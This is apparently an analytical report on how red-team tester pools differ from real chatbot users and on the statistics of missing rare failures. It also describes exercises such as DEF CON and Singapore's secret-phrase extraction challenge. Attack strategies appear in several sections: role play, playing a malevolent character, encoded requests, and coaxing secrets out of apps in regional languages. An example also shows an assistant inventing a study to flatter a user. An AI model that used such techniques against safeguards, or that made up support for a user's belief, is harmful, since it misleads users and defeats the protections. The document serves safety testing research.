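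Of the children who used AI, 57% had sought information or advice about their health or body, and fewer had asked about their feelings. The children who used AI most were also lonelier. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Loneliness may lead children to use AI, or heavy use may make them lonelier. Either way, the consequence for testing is that lonely children account for a larger share of young users' conversations than of young users.

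Developers will also hear about only some of what goes wrong. Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% reported that one had said or shown something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

These surveys describe minors much better than Signals does, but they cover one country and rely on what children remember and are willing to admit. They cannot show how many messages come from minors, so nobody can combine them with OpenAI's figures to calculate the true age distribution.

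### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total.

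ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. At that scale, these rates correspond to about 490,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about a million in each of the other groups.

To measure this, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. A detection system then flagged matching conversations in real traffic. But when a problem is rare, even a very accurate system makes many mistakes.

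Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag about 700 people, or 0.07%. A system that never raises a false alarm but misses half the cases will also flag 700 if the true number is 1,400. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same flagged share can fit true rates that differ by almost a factor of three. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of cases, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

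The system can only detect distress that users put into words. A man who is planning suicide but asks only for help with a will might leave no explicit sign. The weekly rate also understates how many people are affected over a year, because some of those in crisis in June will not have been in crisis in March. On the other hand, the system flags possible signs, so some of the people flagged will have been well.

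According to OpenAI, only 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the share of users who showed such signs. If these users send about as many messages as others do, roughly one in seven of their messages shows a sign. Because the figures are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about one in five to one in fourteen, but most of what these users write apparently looks ordinary. A tester who plays such a user and describes a delusion in every message therefore imitates them poorly.

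The estimates are now more than a year old, and both the models and the number of users have changed. OpenAI warned that the rates might change significantly as its methods improved and that later measurements might not be comparable. A lower rate in a later report could mean a smaller share of users was in distress, or that OpenAI had made its detection system stricter.

### Users and testers compared

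Testers differ from users most clearly in age. Minors use assistants in large numbers but appear in none of the published descriptions of testers. Purpose also differs, since red teamers set out to cause failures and hardly any users do. Language probably differs a lot too, though OpenAI's red teams became more varied between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The evidence on age among adults is more mixed. Anthropic's survey of crowdworkers had no respondents in the age group that now sends nearly a third of adults' messages to ChatGPT. But two of its 115 respondents (1.7%) were 65 or over, a little below the 2.7% of messages that people of that age send. Old people seem to be rare among both testers and users, so testers who matched today's users would still include few of them.

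No published figures allow a proper comparison of testers' and users' states of mind. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on distress in 2025, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. They had professional knowledge of psychosis and suicide, but OpenAI does not report how many of them, if any, had lived experience of either.

No row of the table compares testers and users of the same product in the same year. The last column lists the main mismatches.

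| Trait | Users | Testers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30.6% of adults' ChatGPT messages from ages 18–24 and 2.7% from 65 and over, September 2026; 64% of Americans aged 13–17 use chatbots, autumn 2025 | Of 115 Anthropic crowdworkers, none aged 18–24 and two aged 65 or over, 2022; seven of 17 practitioners in China under 25 | Messages against people; different companies and countries, up to four years apart |
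| Education | No breakdown in Signals | About two thirds of Anthropic's crowdworkers had a degree, 2022; OpenAI's GPT-4 experts leaned towards the highly educated, 2023 | Only the US population (32.9% with a degree) is available for comparison |
| Country | Fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia, July 2023 to June 2026 | Anthropic's crowdworkers all in the United States, 2022; GPT-4o red teamers from 29 countries, 2024 | Growth rates against a count of countries |
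| Language | More than half of adult ChatGPT users mainly use a language other than English, June 2026 | 45 languages among more than 100 GPT-4o red teamers, 2024 | Users' main language against every language testers speak; two years apart |
| Purpose | 67.8% of adults' ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, September 2026 | Red teamers try to cause failures; early-access partners for GPT-5.5 probably did mostly work, 2026 | Observed use against assigned tasks; the partners' purpose is an inference |
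| State of mind | Per week, 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% with heightened attachment to ChatGPT, October 2025 | 106 of 115 Anthropic crowdworkers reported no disability; no category specifically for mental illness, 2022 | Signs in one week's conversations against conditions people reported in a survey; different companies, three years apart |

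## How many testers it takes to find failures that affect few users

A developer could remove most of these mismatches by drawing its testers at random from its users. The testers would then match the users in age, language and purpose, apart from chance differences. But unless the pool of testers were very large, it would probably still miss failures that affect few people.

### The chance that every tester misses a failure

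Let s be the share of the pool that belongs to the affected group. Let q be the probability that a member of that group finds the failure when testing, which requires the tester to try the right thing, the assistant to fail, and someone to notice. A randomly chosen tester therefore finds the failure with probability sq and misses it with probability 1 − sq. If one tester's miss doesn't change the probability of another's, n testers all miss the failure with probability (1 − sq)^n.

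OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault that appears in one in ten tests by people in this group (q = 0.1, an invented figure). A pool of 5,000 random users would contain seven or eight people from the group and would miss the fault with probability (1 − 0.00015)^5,000, or 47%. Fifty testers who all came from the group would miss it with probability 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

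Suppose that after release an assistant has 800 million weekly users, somewhat more than ChatGPT had in mid-2025. About 1.2 million of them would belong to this group in a given week, and the same fault would affect about 120,000 of those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that language models are used so much that behaviour developers could hardly have observed in testing will occur regularly in public.

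The table compares several pools of testers. The fourth row is based on the assumption, again without evidence, that people standing in for suicidal users trigger the fault a tenth as often as suicidal users do.

| Pool | Testers | Chance that a given tester finds the failure | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 5,000 | 0.015% | 47% |
| Random users | 20,000 | 0.015% | 5% |
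| Members of the affected group | 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Stand-ins for the affected group | 50 | 1% | 61% |
| People for whom the failure never occurs | Any number | 0 | 100% |

A proportionate sample is unsuited to finding rare, severe failures, but it works well for common ones. If a failure occurs in 5% of every user's conversations, a random sample of 100 users will miss it less than 1% of the time.

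Hiring more stand-ins can make up for their low q, and 300 of them would find the fault 95% of the time. This matters because a developer could hardly recruit fifty people who are planning suicide. But if the stand-ins never behave in ways that trigger the fault, their q is zero, and hiring more of them won't help.

### What a clean result rules out

Testers who find no failures still provide some information about how common failures are. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm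 of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

Kaur applies the rule to red teaming. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. By the same rule, if none of 5,000 random users encounters a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 480,000 people a week in the example above.

Drug regulators face the same problem with subgroups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule also applies to subgroups by age or gender. In that case, n is the number of people in the subgroup. If seven of the 5,000 random testers are suicidal and none encounters the fault, it could still occur in up to about a third of tests by such users. (This figure comes from the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few people.) Fifty clean tests by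 members of the group would lower that limit to about 6%.

Whether testers find a failure also depends on how they look for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Tests in which each person spends ten minutes with an assistant show very little about how it behaves after three weeks. More generally, Kaur points out that finding no failures in testing puts no limit on the failure rate after release unless one assumes something about how the tests relate to real use. For example, a thousand adult testers could all miss a failure that occurs only with children.

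### Estimating overall rates from a targeted sample

A developer can correct the exaggerated failure rates of a targeted sample by weighting each group by its share of users. In a made-up example, minors are 10% of users, and a failure occurs in 8% of their conversations but only 1% of adults' conversations. If all users talk equally often, the overall rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.7%. If half the testers were minors, failures would occur in 4.5% of test conversations, and weighting would bring the estimate back to 1.7%. Testing only adults would give an estimate of 1%, however many took part.

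The correction is accurate only if the assumed shares of users are accurate. If minors were 20% of users, the true rate would be 2.4%, and a developer that believed they were 10% would underestimate it. Since some minors claim to be adults, even the developer may not know their true share.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows tests to follow a different distribution from real use, as when beta testers bring different tasks, provided that the ratio of a task's probability in real use to its probability in testing is known and never exceeds some limit. For a group that is missing from the tests, the ratio would be its share of users divided by zero, so reweighting the tests can't correct the estimate. Where developers choose the tasks themselves, they can keep the ratio within a limit by drawing a fixed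 share of the tests at random from expected use. If that share is a tenth, no test needs a weight above ten.

Unequal weights usually make an overall estimate less precise. A rule of thumb from the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing it by the sum of the squared weights. The result is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. In a pool of 50 minors and 50 adults, each minor has a weight of 0.2 (10% of users divided by 50% of the pool) and each adult a weight of 1.8. These 100 testers give about the same precision as 61 equally weighted ones (100²/164).

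Kish's formula underestimates the sample's precision here because it assumes that the outcome varies about equally in all groups. Failures are more common among minors, so the extra minors are quite informative, and a direct calculation gives the same precision as about 95 random users. The standard error is still about 1.3 percentage points, so 100 conversations are far too few to measure a rate of 1.7%.

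The loss of precision is greater for very small groups. If half the pool came from the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning, each of those testers would have a weight of 0.003, and a pool of 100 would estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 50 testers drawn at random from all users. That loss is reasonable if it helps find the failure, and the overall rate is a bad way to report the failure anyway. A failure in a tenth of these users' conversations adds only 0.015 percentage points to the overall rate, which a developer deciding on a release would barely notice. Developers should therefore look at each group's rate separately.

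### Why headcounts mislead

Published descriptions of tester pools mostly give the number of people, but testers may do very different amounts of work. In 2022, the busiest 50 or so of Anthropic's crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while the other 250 or so averaged about 30. If only one worker in the pool spoke Vietnamese, the amount of testing done by a Vietnamese speaker would depend heavily on which group that worker was in.

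One way to measure this is the effective number of testers, 1/Σp², where p is each tester's share of the work. This is Kish's formula with amounts of work in place of weights. If 300 people each did the same amount, the effective number would be 300. If the work was split evenly among the 50 busy workers and evenly among the other 250, Σp² is 50 × 0.016² + 250 × 0.0008², or about 0.013, and the effective number is about 77. The chance that the same person wrote two randomly chosen attacks would then be about one in 77. Any unevenness within the two groups would lower the effective number further.

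The number of attacks also overstates the variety of the testing. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term that started with a certain letter and described a certain group. A worker could finish paid tasks quickly by changing only the letter and the group. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. The researchers checked that neither the busiest workers nor the most and least effective ones had distorted the main results. But those results compared the safety of different models and did not measure how many kinds of failure the pool of workers could find.

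Statisticians correct for such similarity with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related trials in a cluster and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. Kaur calculates that with clusters of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 such prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur applies a stricter rule to an expert who adapts each attempt to the last, counting a hundred attempts in one campaign as a single trial.

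Using the same testers repeatedly also makes it easier to miss a failure that only some members of a group can trigger. Suppose that half the members trigger it in a fifth of their conversations and the other half never do, so the average q is still 0.1. Fifty members with one conversation each miss the failure 0.5% of the time. Five members with ten conversations each, the same total, miss it 5% of the time, because all or nearly all of them may belong to the half that never triggers it.

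### The five-user rule

Software designers were debating how many testers they needed long before chatbots existed. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) studied eleven evaluations of products such as word processors and telephone banking systems. In some, ordinary users tried the product, and in others, evaluators inspected it. Nielsen and Landauer found that i people discover about N(1 − (1 − λ)^i) problems, where N is the number of problems in the product and λ is the chance that one person reveals an average problem. The term (1 − λ)^i is the formula for a missed failure, with λ in place of sq.

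The average λ was 0.31, so five users find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 85%, of the problems. Based on this result, *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) advises a company that can afford 15 users to run three tests with five users each and fix the product between tests. The advice became famous, and it suits problems that affect many users, such as a confusing website menu. But 0.31 is about 2,000 times the λ of 0.00015 in the example of suicidal users.

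MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that even for ordinary software, the 85% applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only if the tasks and the kind of user stay the same. The rule does not fit open-ended exploration, and most use of an AI assistant is open-ended. Results also vary by chance. When researchers drew random sets of five from a larger group of participants, some sets found 99% of the problems and others only 55%.

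An average λ can also hide problems that are very hard to find. Suppose that half of a product's problems have a λ of 0.6 and the other half 0.02, which again averages 0.31. Five users would find 54% of the problems and 15 users would find 63%, although the formula with the average λ predicts nearly 100% for 15 users. Almost all the missed problems would be ones with a λ of 0.02. Nielsen and Landauer saw signs of this in an office suite, where λ was 0.12. Fifteen users found 145 problems, but 76 of those came up with only one user each, so there were probably more to find.

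Nielsen wrote that the formula behind his five-user recommendation holds only for comparable users, so a site for both children and parents needs testers from both groups. He advised testing three or four people per group if there are two groups, and three per group if there are more, because many problems are common to all groups. Testing each group separately is sound advice for AI assistants too, but his numbers are much too small for finding severe failures. Three testers from a group will all miss a failure with a q of 0.1 about 73% of the time.

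Evaluators' skill also affects how many problems they find. When evaluators inspected a telephone banking system, a single non-specialist found 22% of the known problems on average, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of system 60%. This supports developers who prefer experts, at least for problems they can recognise without being the user.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

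*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from limited testing. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses in one test may succeed once in a thousand tries. The paper therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did so once.

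The risk is often concentrated in a few prompts, so an average q would be misleading. Jones and colleagues looked at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the expected highest probability rises roughly in a straight line with the number of prompts, and they extended this line to larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as getting instructions for dangerous chemicals, were within a factor of ten of the true value. This helps developers who would otherwise see 900 refusals and conclude that there was no problem.

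However, the method assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts after release. In the misuse experiments, another AI model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Nine hundred prompts by adults can help forecast what happens with 90,000 prompts by adults, but not what happens with prompts by teenagers who write differently.

Other methods measure rare outputs with less computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, let a model begin many replies and repeatedly shift computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure. This helps when the failure is rare because the model seldom produces it (a small q). If it is rare because few users write the prompt that leads to it, someone still has to supply that prompt, and more computing power can't compensate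 for an s of zero.

Li and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. They build on a 1953 method for estimating how likely the next animal observed is to belong to a new species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to come, as with the 76 problems in the office suite. Li and colleagues' version lets developers check the estimate after every test and stop when it is low enough. With ordinary statistics this would be misleading, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a low estimate by luck.

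They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. This can help a developer decide whether to keep testing, but it gives little protection to small groups. In the example, the failure affecting suicidal users occurs in 0.015% of conversations, so a developer could get the chance of any new failure down to 0.1% without ever seeing this one.

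Very large samples of real conversations can do better than any of the pools in the table. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misalignment. They assumed that their automated audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and calculated that it would probably catch everything more common than about 3 in 100,000. The invented failure would appear about 105 times in their sample, so an audit like this should find it, as long as it is visible in a single reply.

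But this also depends on who is in the sample. Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with attached files, and they excluded Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations users do not want in their history. If people in distress prefer that mode, s could be much lower in the sample than among users. For a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing conversations in which misalignment is more likely and correcting for the bias afterwards, which is targeted sampling applied to conversations instead of people.

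### When testers all miss for the same reason

All these calculations treat testers as independent once they are in the pool. If q differs among randomly chosen members of the group, the average q still gives the right answer as long as each member tests once. The calculations become unreliable when something lowers q for everybody at once, such as a shared list of tasks, a short time limit or a grader who does not recognise the problem.

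Suppose that a failure can appear only in long conversations, where q is 0.2, and that the developer doesn't know whether length matters. If it gives all 50 testers from the affected group short sessions, they will all miss the failure. If the developer is equally likely to choose short or long sessions for all of them, the chance of a miss is 50%. The average q is still 0.1, for which the formula gives a 0.5% chance of a miss.

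Hiring another 50 people for the same sessions would not help. Giving short sessions to 25 of the original testers and long sessions to another 25 would cut the chance of missing the failure to 0.8^25, or 0.4%.

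## What testers think to try

A whole group of testers can also miss a failure because they have similar ideas about what to type. Those ideas depend partly on the instructions, but also on why the testers take part, which languages they write in, and what they know about the places where people use the assistant.

### What Anthropic's crowdworkers tried

Anthropic published the instructions and the attacks from its 2022 project, so outsiders can compare them. The crowdworkers had to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They saw a short list of example topics and wrote a plan before each conversation. Anthropic asked them to keep going for four turns, and most conversations were no longer than that.

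Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common topics, followed by violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the rarer topics.

This is close to what Anthropic had asked for. Someone trying to make a model say offensive things will probably start with insults and prejudice. The workers could also avoid any subject that upset them, so the small number of attacks about self-harm is no evidence that the models handled that subject well. The most popular topics weren't always the most successful. For example, requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

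None of the 324 workers asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some Python. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that testers might have tried this if the pool had included more experts or if the instructions, which they had kept open to encourage creativity, had mentioned such attacks. The data can't show whether either change would have worked. Some of the workers may well have known how to program, but their task was to make an AI say offensive things, which gave them little reason to ask for code.

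Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found a kind of attack that was missing from the crowd's 38,961. They asked the assistant to play a malevolent character, and it complied because it had been trained to be helpful. A different group of testers therefore found a different failure, but probably because they knew how the model worked rather than because they resembled users.

The reviewers had to label many attacks "other" because none of the 20 tags on the researchers' list fit. Even workers with a fairly narrow task tried things the list didn't cover, which is an argument for leaving testers some freedom.

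### Attackers and sincere users

Some people red team language models without a developer's list of topics. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 of them and describes the activity as "limit-seeking", without malicious intent. The participants mainly wanted to play games, create content or discover risks, and used techniques such as rhetoric and fiction to get past a model's limits.

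A tester needs some idea of where a limit is before looking for it. An attacker, or a tester playing one, disguises a request because he knows it is bad. A sincere user has nothing to disguise, but he may bring a false belief, a plan he doesn't mention, or a custom the assistant doesn't recognise, and he doesn't think of the conversation as a test.

Three invented users have harmless intentions of this kind. A gardener believes that tomatoes ripen faster if he reads to them, and asks which novels suit which variety. The assistant goes along with this and makes up a study to support it. A grandfather asks how long egg sandwiches keep without a fridge. He doesn't mention that he plans to bury them in a tin for a treasure hunt in July, so the assistant gives an answer for a cool kitchen. A woman asks which dishes her grandmother would like this spring. The grandmother died in 2009, and the family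 lays a meal at her grave every year, but an assistant trained to notice delusions might suggest that the woman see a doctor.

A test plan based on the developer's policies would include none of these, because it starts with forbidden content and lists ways to obtain it. Its section on misinformation would probably cover elections and vaccines, but not tomatoes. Adding the three cases would help little, since users will come up with thousands of others. The harm in the sleepless warehouse clerk's conversation is serious, and that conversation has the same structure as the gardener's, though a developer might reasonably reply that the gardener's stomach ache matters less than a bioweapon.

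Users with no false belief or hidden plan can also get a bad result from innocent input. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes how a participant at one of the group's events typed "good nurses" into Latent Diffusion, an image generator, and got images unsuitable for a workplace. She was trying to recreate a demonstration of bias and found this failure by accident.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 22 practitioners overlooked the user. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts. They judged a set of prompts by how often it made models fail and how much of the space it covered. Neither measure depends on whether anyone would ever type those prompts.

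Nineteen practitioners worked only with single prompts, not conversations. The practitioners generally didn't ask how risks might differ for the young or the old. None had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

The 22 practitioners often chose topics for personal reasons or inherited them from earlier work. One mostly used prompts about illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another, in Israel, was building a set of prompts about stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Ten reused existing datasets and the definitions of harm in them. One of these ten found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words.

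Only 22 of the 76 people invited took part, and only three of them worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence of how a large developer writes its private tests. It is better evidence about public datasets, which later researchers reuse. If nobody considered a group of users when writing the original dataset, that group can also be missing from the studies that build on it.

### Public contests

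The 2023 contest at DEF CON drew on a much wider public. Its 2,244 participants tested eight models over two and a half days and produced more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organisers' main findings. The conversations averaged roughly ten messages each, based on the total in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

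The organisers set 21 challenges. In one, which appears in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. In another, the participant had to get the model to claim a qualification it didn't have, such as being a licensed therapist. Participants chose their own words, but the organisers had already decided what would count as a failure.

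Role play, requests for stories and speaking with authority about a topic were among the most successful strategies. The organisers noticed that ordinary users do similar things. People tell a chatbot their preferences and details of their lives, which may push it towards the answer they want to hear.

A red teamer who confidently asserts something false may type the same sentence as a gardener who believes it, so a red team could also find the failure that the gardener would encounter. This weakens the contrast between attackers and sincere users. Afterwards, though, they will probably behave differently, because the red teamer has succeeded and moves on to the next challenge, while the gardener keeps asking for advice about his beans.

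In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office that people "with different backgrounds and expertise" must continuously test AI systems. The red-teaming event discussed there had included people from community organisations and 16 community colleges. But the organisers were still analysing the results at the time, and in the main findings they later published, they compared strategies, not participants' backgrounds. The models were also hard to compare, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra safeguards.

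In the next year's contest, according to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They received cash if they convinced a panel from OLMo's safety programme that the model's public documentation needed to change. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this event "less flashy and more procedural" and contrasts it with the earlier hunt for one-off prompts. A single rude answer would hardly have justified changing the documentation, so the hackers had a reason to look for patterns.

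In both years the public tested existing models. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They object that participants can only evaluate finished systems and have no direct influence on those still in development. They also ask who gets to define bad behaviour. A school cook at such an event might show that a model gives poor advice about allergies, but only if a challenge awards points for it. Singh and colleagues also credit these events with teaching the public how AI systems fail.

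### What local testers found

The experts who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had more freedom to follow their own interests. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s red team*, a Financial Times article, that they each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If there were 50 testers, the group worked for at most 2,000 hours in total, or about one person's working year.

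Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi. It made things up in both languages, but the proportion of invented names, numbers and events was higher in Farsi. Pakzad tested both languages, so the difference can't come from the tester's background, although the questions may have differed.

Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. He got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups. He told Murgia that the model once "acted like a white person talking to me". Another tester might have received the same answers without noticing the tone. But one lawyer with at most 40 hours could test very little of what people in Kenya might ask, let alone the rest of Africa.

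A tester's background can also lead to a useful test that the model passes. Maarten Sap, a researcher who is queer, tried hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, which is meant to change a person's sexual orientation. The model did not recommend it, even when Sap posed as a religious person or someone from the American South.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a much larger test of this kind with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, spent half a day looking for cultural bias in four models. They wrote prompts in English and in a language of their region. Another 308 people took part online in December.

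Participants had to pose as benign users, which is unusual for a red-teaming contest. Under the instructions, they could ask how to tell their boss about doubts over employing a woman who might soon be pregnant, but they could not ask outright for a story in which a woman fails because women are less capable.

The experts also helped decide which biases to look for. IMDA started from the categories of an American benchmark, and the Indian experts added caste, which the benchmark lacked. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that young people in their country often face prejudice because people consider their elders wiser.

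Some failures were noticeable only to people with local knowledge, even in English. One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. Most foreigners would miss what a Singaporean would notice, that the names are Chinese, Indian and Malay and each is paired with a vice that fits a local stereotype. Assigning the three names at random would produce the same match one time in six, so a careful tester would repeat the prompt.

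Finding other failures also required knowing the language. Thai testers gave a model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom about an old chicken and a snakehead fish, and the model repeated it. The idiom usually describes someone whose experience has made them clever. A tester who didn't know Thai could not have devised this test or recognized the model's error.

### Whether models fail more in other languages

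In the 2024 exercise, the annotators accepted 49.2% of the experts' submissions in English and 67.2% in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that other factors could have affected the result.

The percentages give the share of flagged replies that annotators accepted. They are not failure rates, because they leave out every prompt that led to no flagged reply. If a tester flags 40 replies and the annotator accepts 20, the result is 50%, whether the tester wrote 40 prompts or 4,000. People affiliated with IMDA judged the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, so stricter judging in English could explain part of the gap. The testers may also have written better prompts in the language they knew best.

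A second exercise avoided several of these problems. In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a secret phrase from each of seven simulated apps, ranging from a very simple chatbot to more elaborate systems at the hardest level. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), every tester attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. A tester either found the phrase or didn't, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful.

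The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The regional figures are averages across countries.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording whose intent the app fails to recognise | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Requests for the secret in an altered or encoded form | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Requests wrapped in another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

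Testers did much better in regional languages than in English when they used altered or encoded forms, but hardly better when they wrapped requests in another task. Appeals to authority and custom worked less well in regional languages. Perhaps an appeal to rank succeeds only if the model understands it, but IMDA did not test this.

Because the same people did the same tasks in both languages, differences between testers can't easily explain the gaps. Practice might explain some of them, since a tester who did the English half first would have known the tasks before starting the regional half. Both underlying models have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), probably far fewer than the leading assistants of 2026, so the rates may not apply to those assistants.

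IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, describes one participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get a secret out of an app in English. In Khmer, the app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words.

Another Khmer example is less convincing. A tester asked in English for hints about the app's "beloved expression", and the app refused to reveal its password, SUNFLOWER. In Khmer, a tester claimed to be learning the language and asked for the word that solved the level, and the app revealed it. As IMDA acknowledges, the Khmer request was also more subtle. Even the English refusal hinted at the password by telling the tester to think of what a gardener might grow.

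Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness and finished their easy tasks within 30 minutes. They had no comparable success when they tried the same approach, still in Vietnamese, on apps set up for other languages such as Malay. A developer that has tested an assistant thoroughly in Vietnamese therefore can't assume it has also covered Malay.

The same question can produce different failures in different languages. A practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning that he would ruin his eyes, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged him to keep using it.

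Companies have found such problems in their own products. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a Thai bank's chatbot that was meant only to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. When asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular securities in a reply that could pass for investment advice. The article gives no result for the same question in English, so the subject, rather than the language, may have caused the problem.

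Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise to improve methods for testing models in different languages, which Singapore AISI describes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*.

Testing in more languages doesn't always require testers who speak them. Once someone decides that Khmer matters, a developer could machine-translate the question about special words and try it on every version of an app. Translation would not have helped with the three prisoners, because that prompt was already in English and the tester needed to know what the names implied. Another practitioner warned that multilingual is not the same as multicultural, noting that "that's a good question" is a normal reply in English but sounds odd in Korean.

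### Whether a more varied pool finds more

The case for variety would be stronger if any of these exercises had included a control group. IMDA did not give the 2024 tasks to outsiders, so nobody knows how many of the biases outsiders would have found. The 2026 exercise had the same testers work in different languages, which controls well for a tester's background but can't show what that background contributes. Gollo's and Pakzad's accounts have no comparison group either.

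A varied pool of testers is often also a larger one, and size is an advantage separate from variety. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, 54 experts produced 1,335 accepted submissions in half a day, and 308 online participants produced 1,887 in twelve days. That is about 25 per expert and six per online participant. The experts may have produced more per person because of what they knew, or because they had travelled to Singapore to compete, with training and a deadline. The totals count repeated examples of the same bias, so they don't show which group found more kinds of failure.

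In the same exercise, the instructions visibly affected what testers submitted. IMDA wanted short prompts for a future benchmark, so it limited testers to three per attempt and gave three points for success with one prompt but only one point for success with three. Just one prompt was enough in 86.1% of the accepted submissions. The results show that bias can appear quickly, but not whether it is worse in longer conversations, which the rules excluded.

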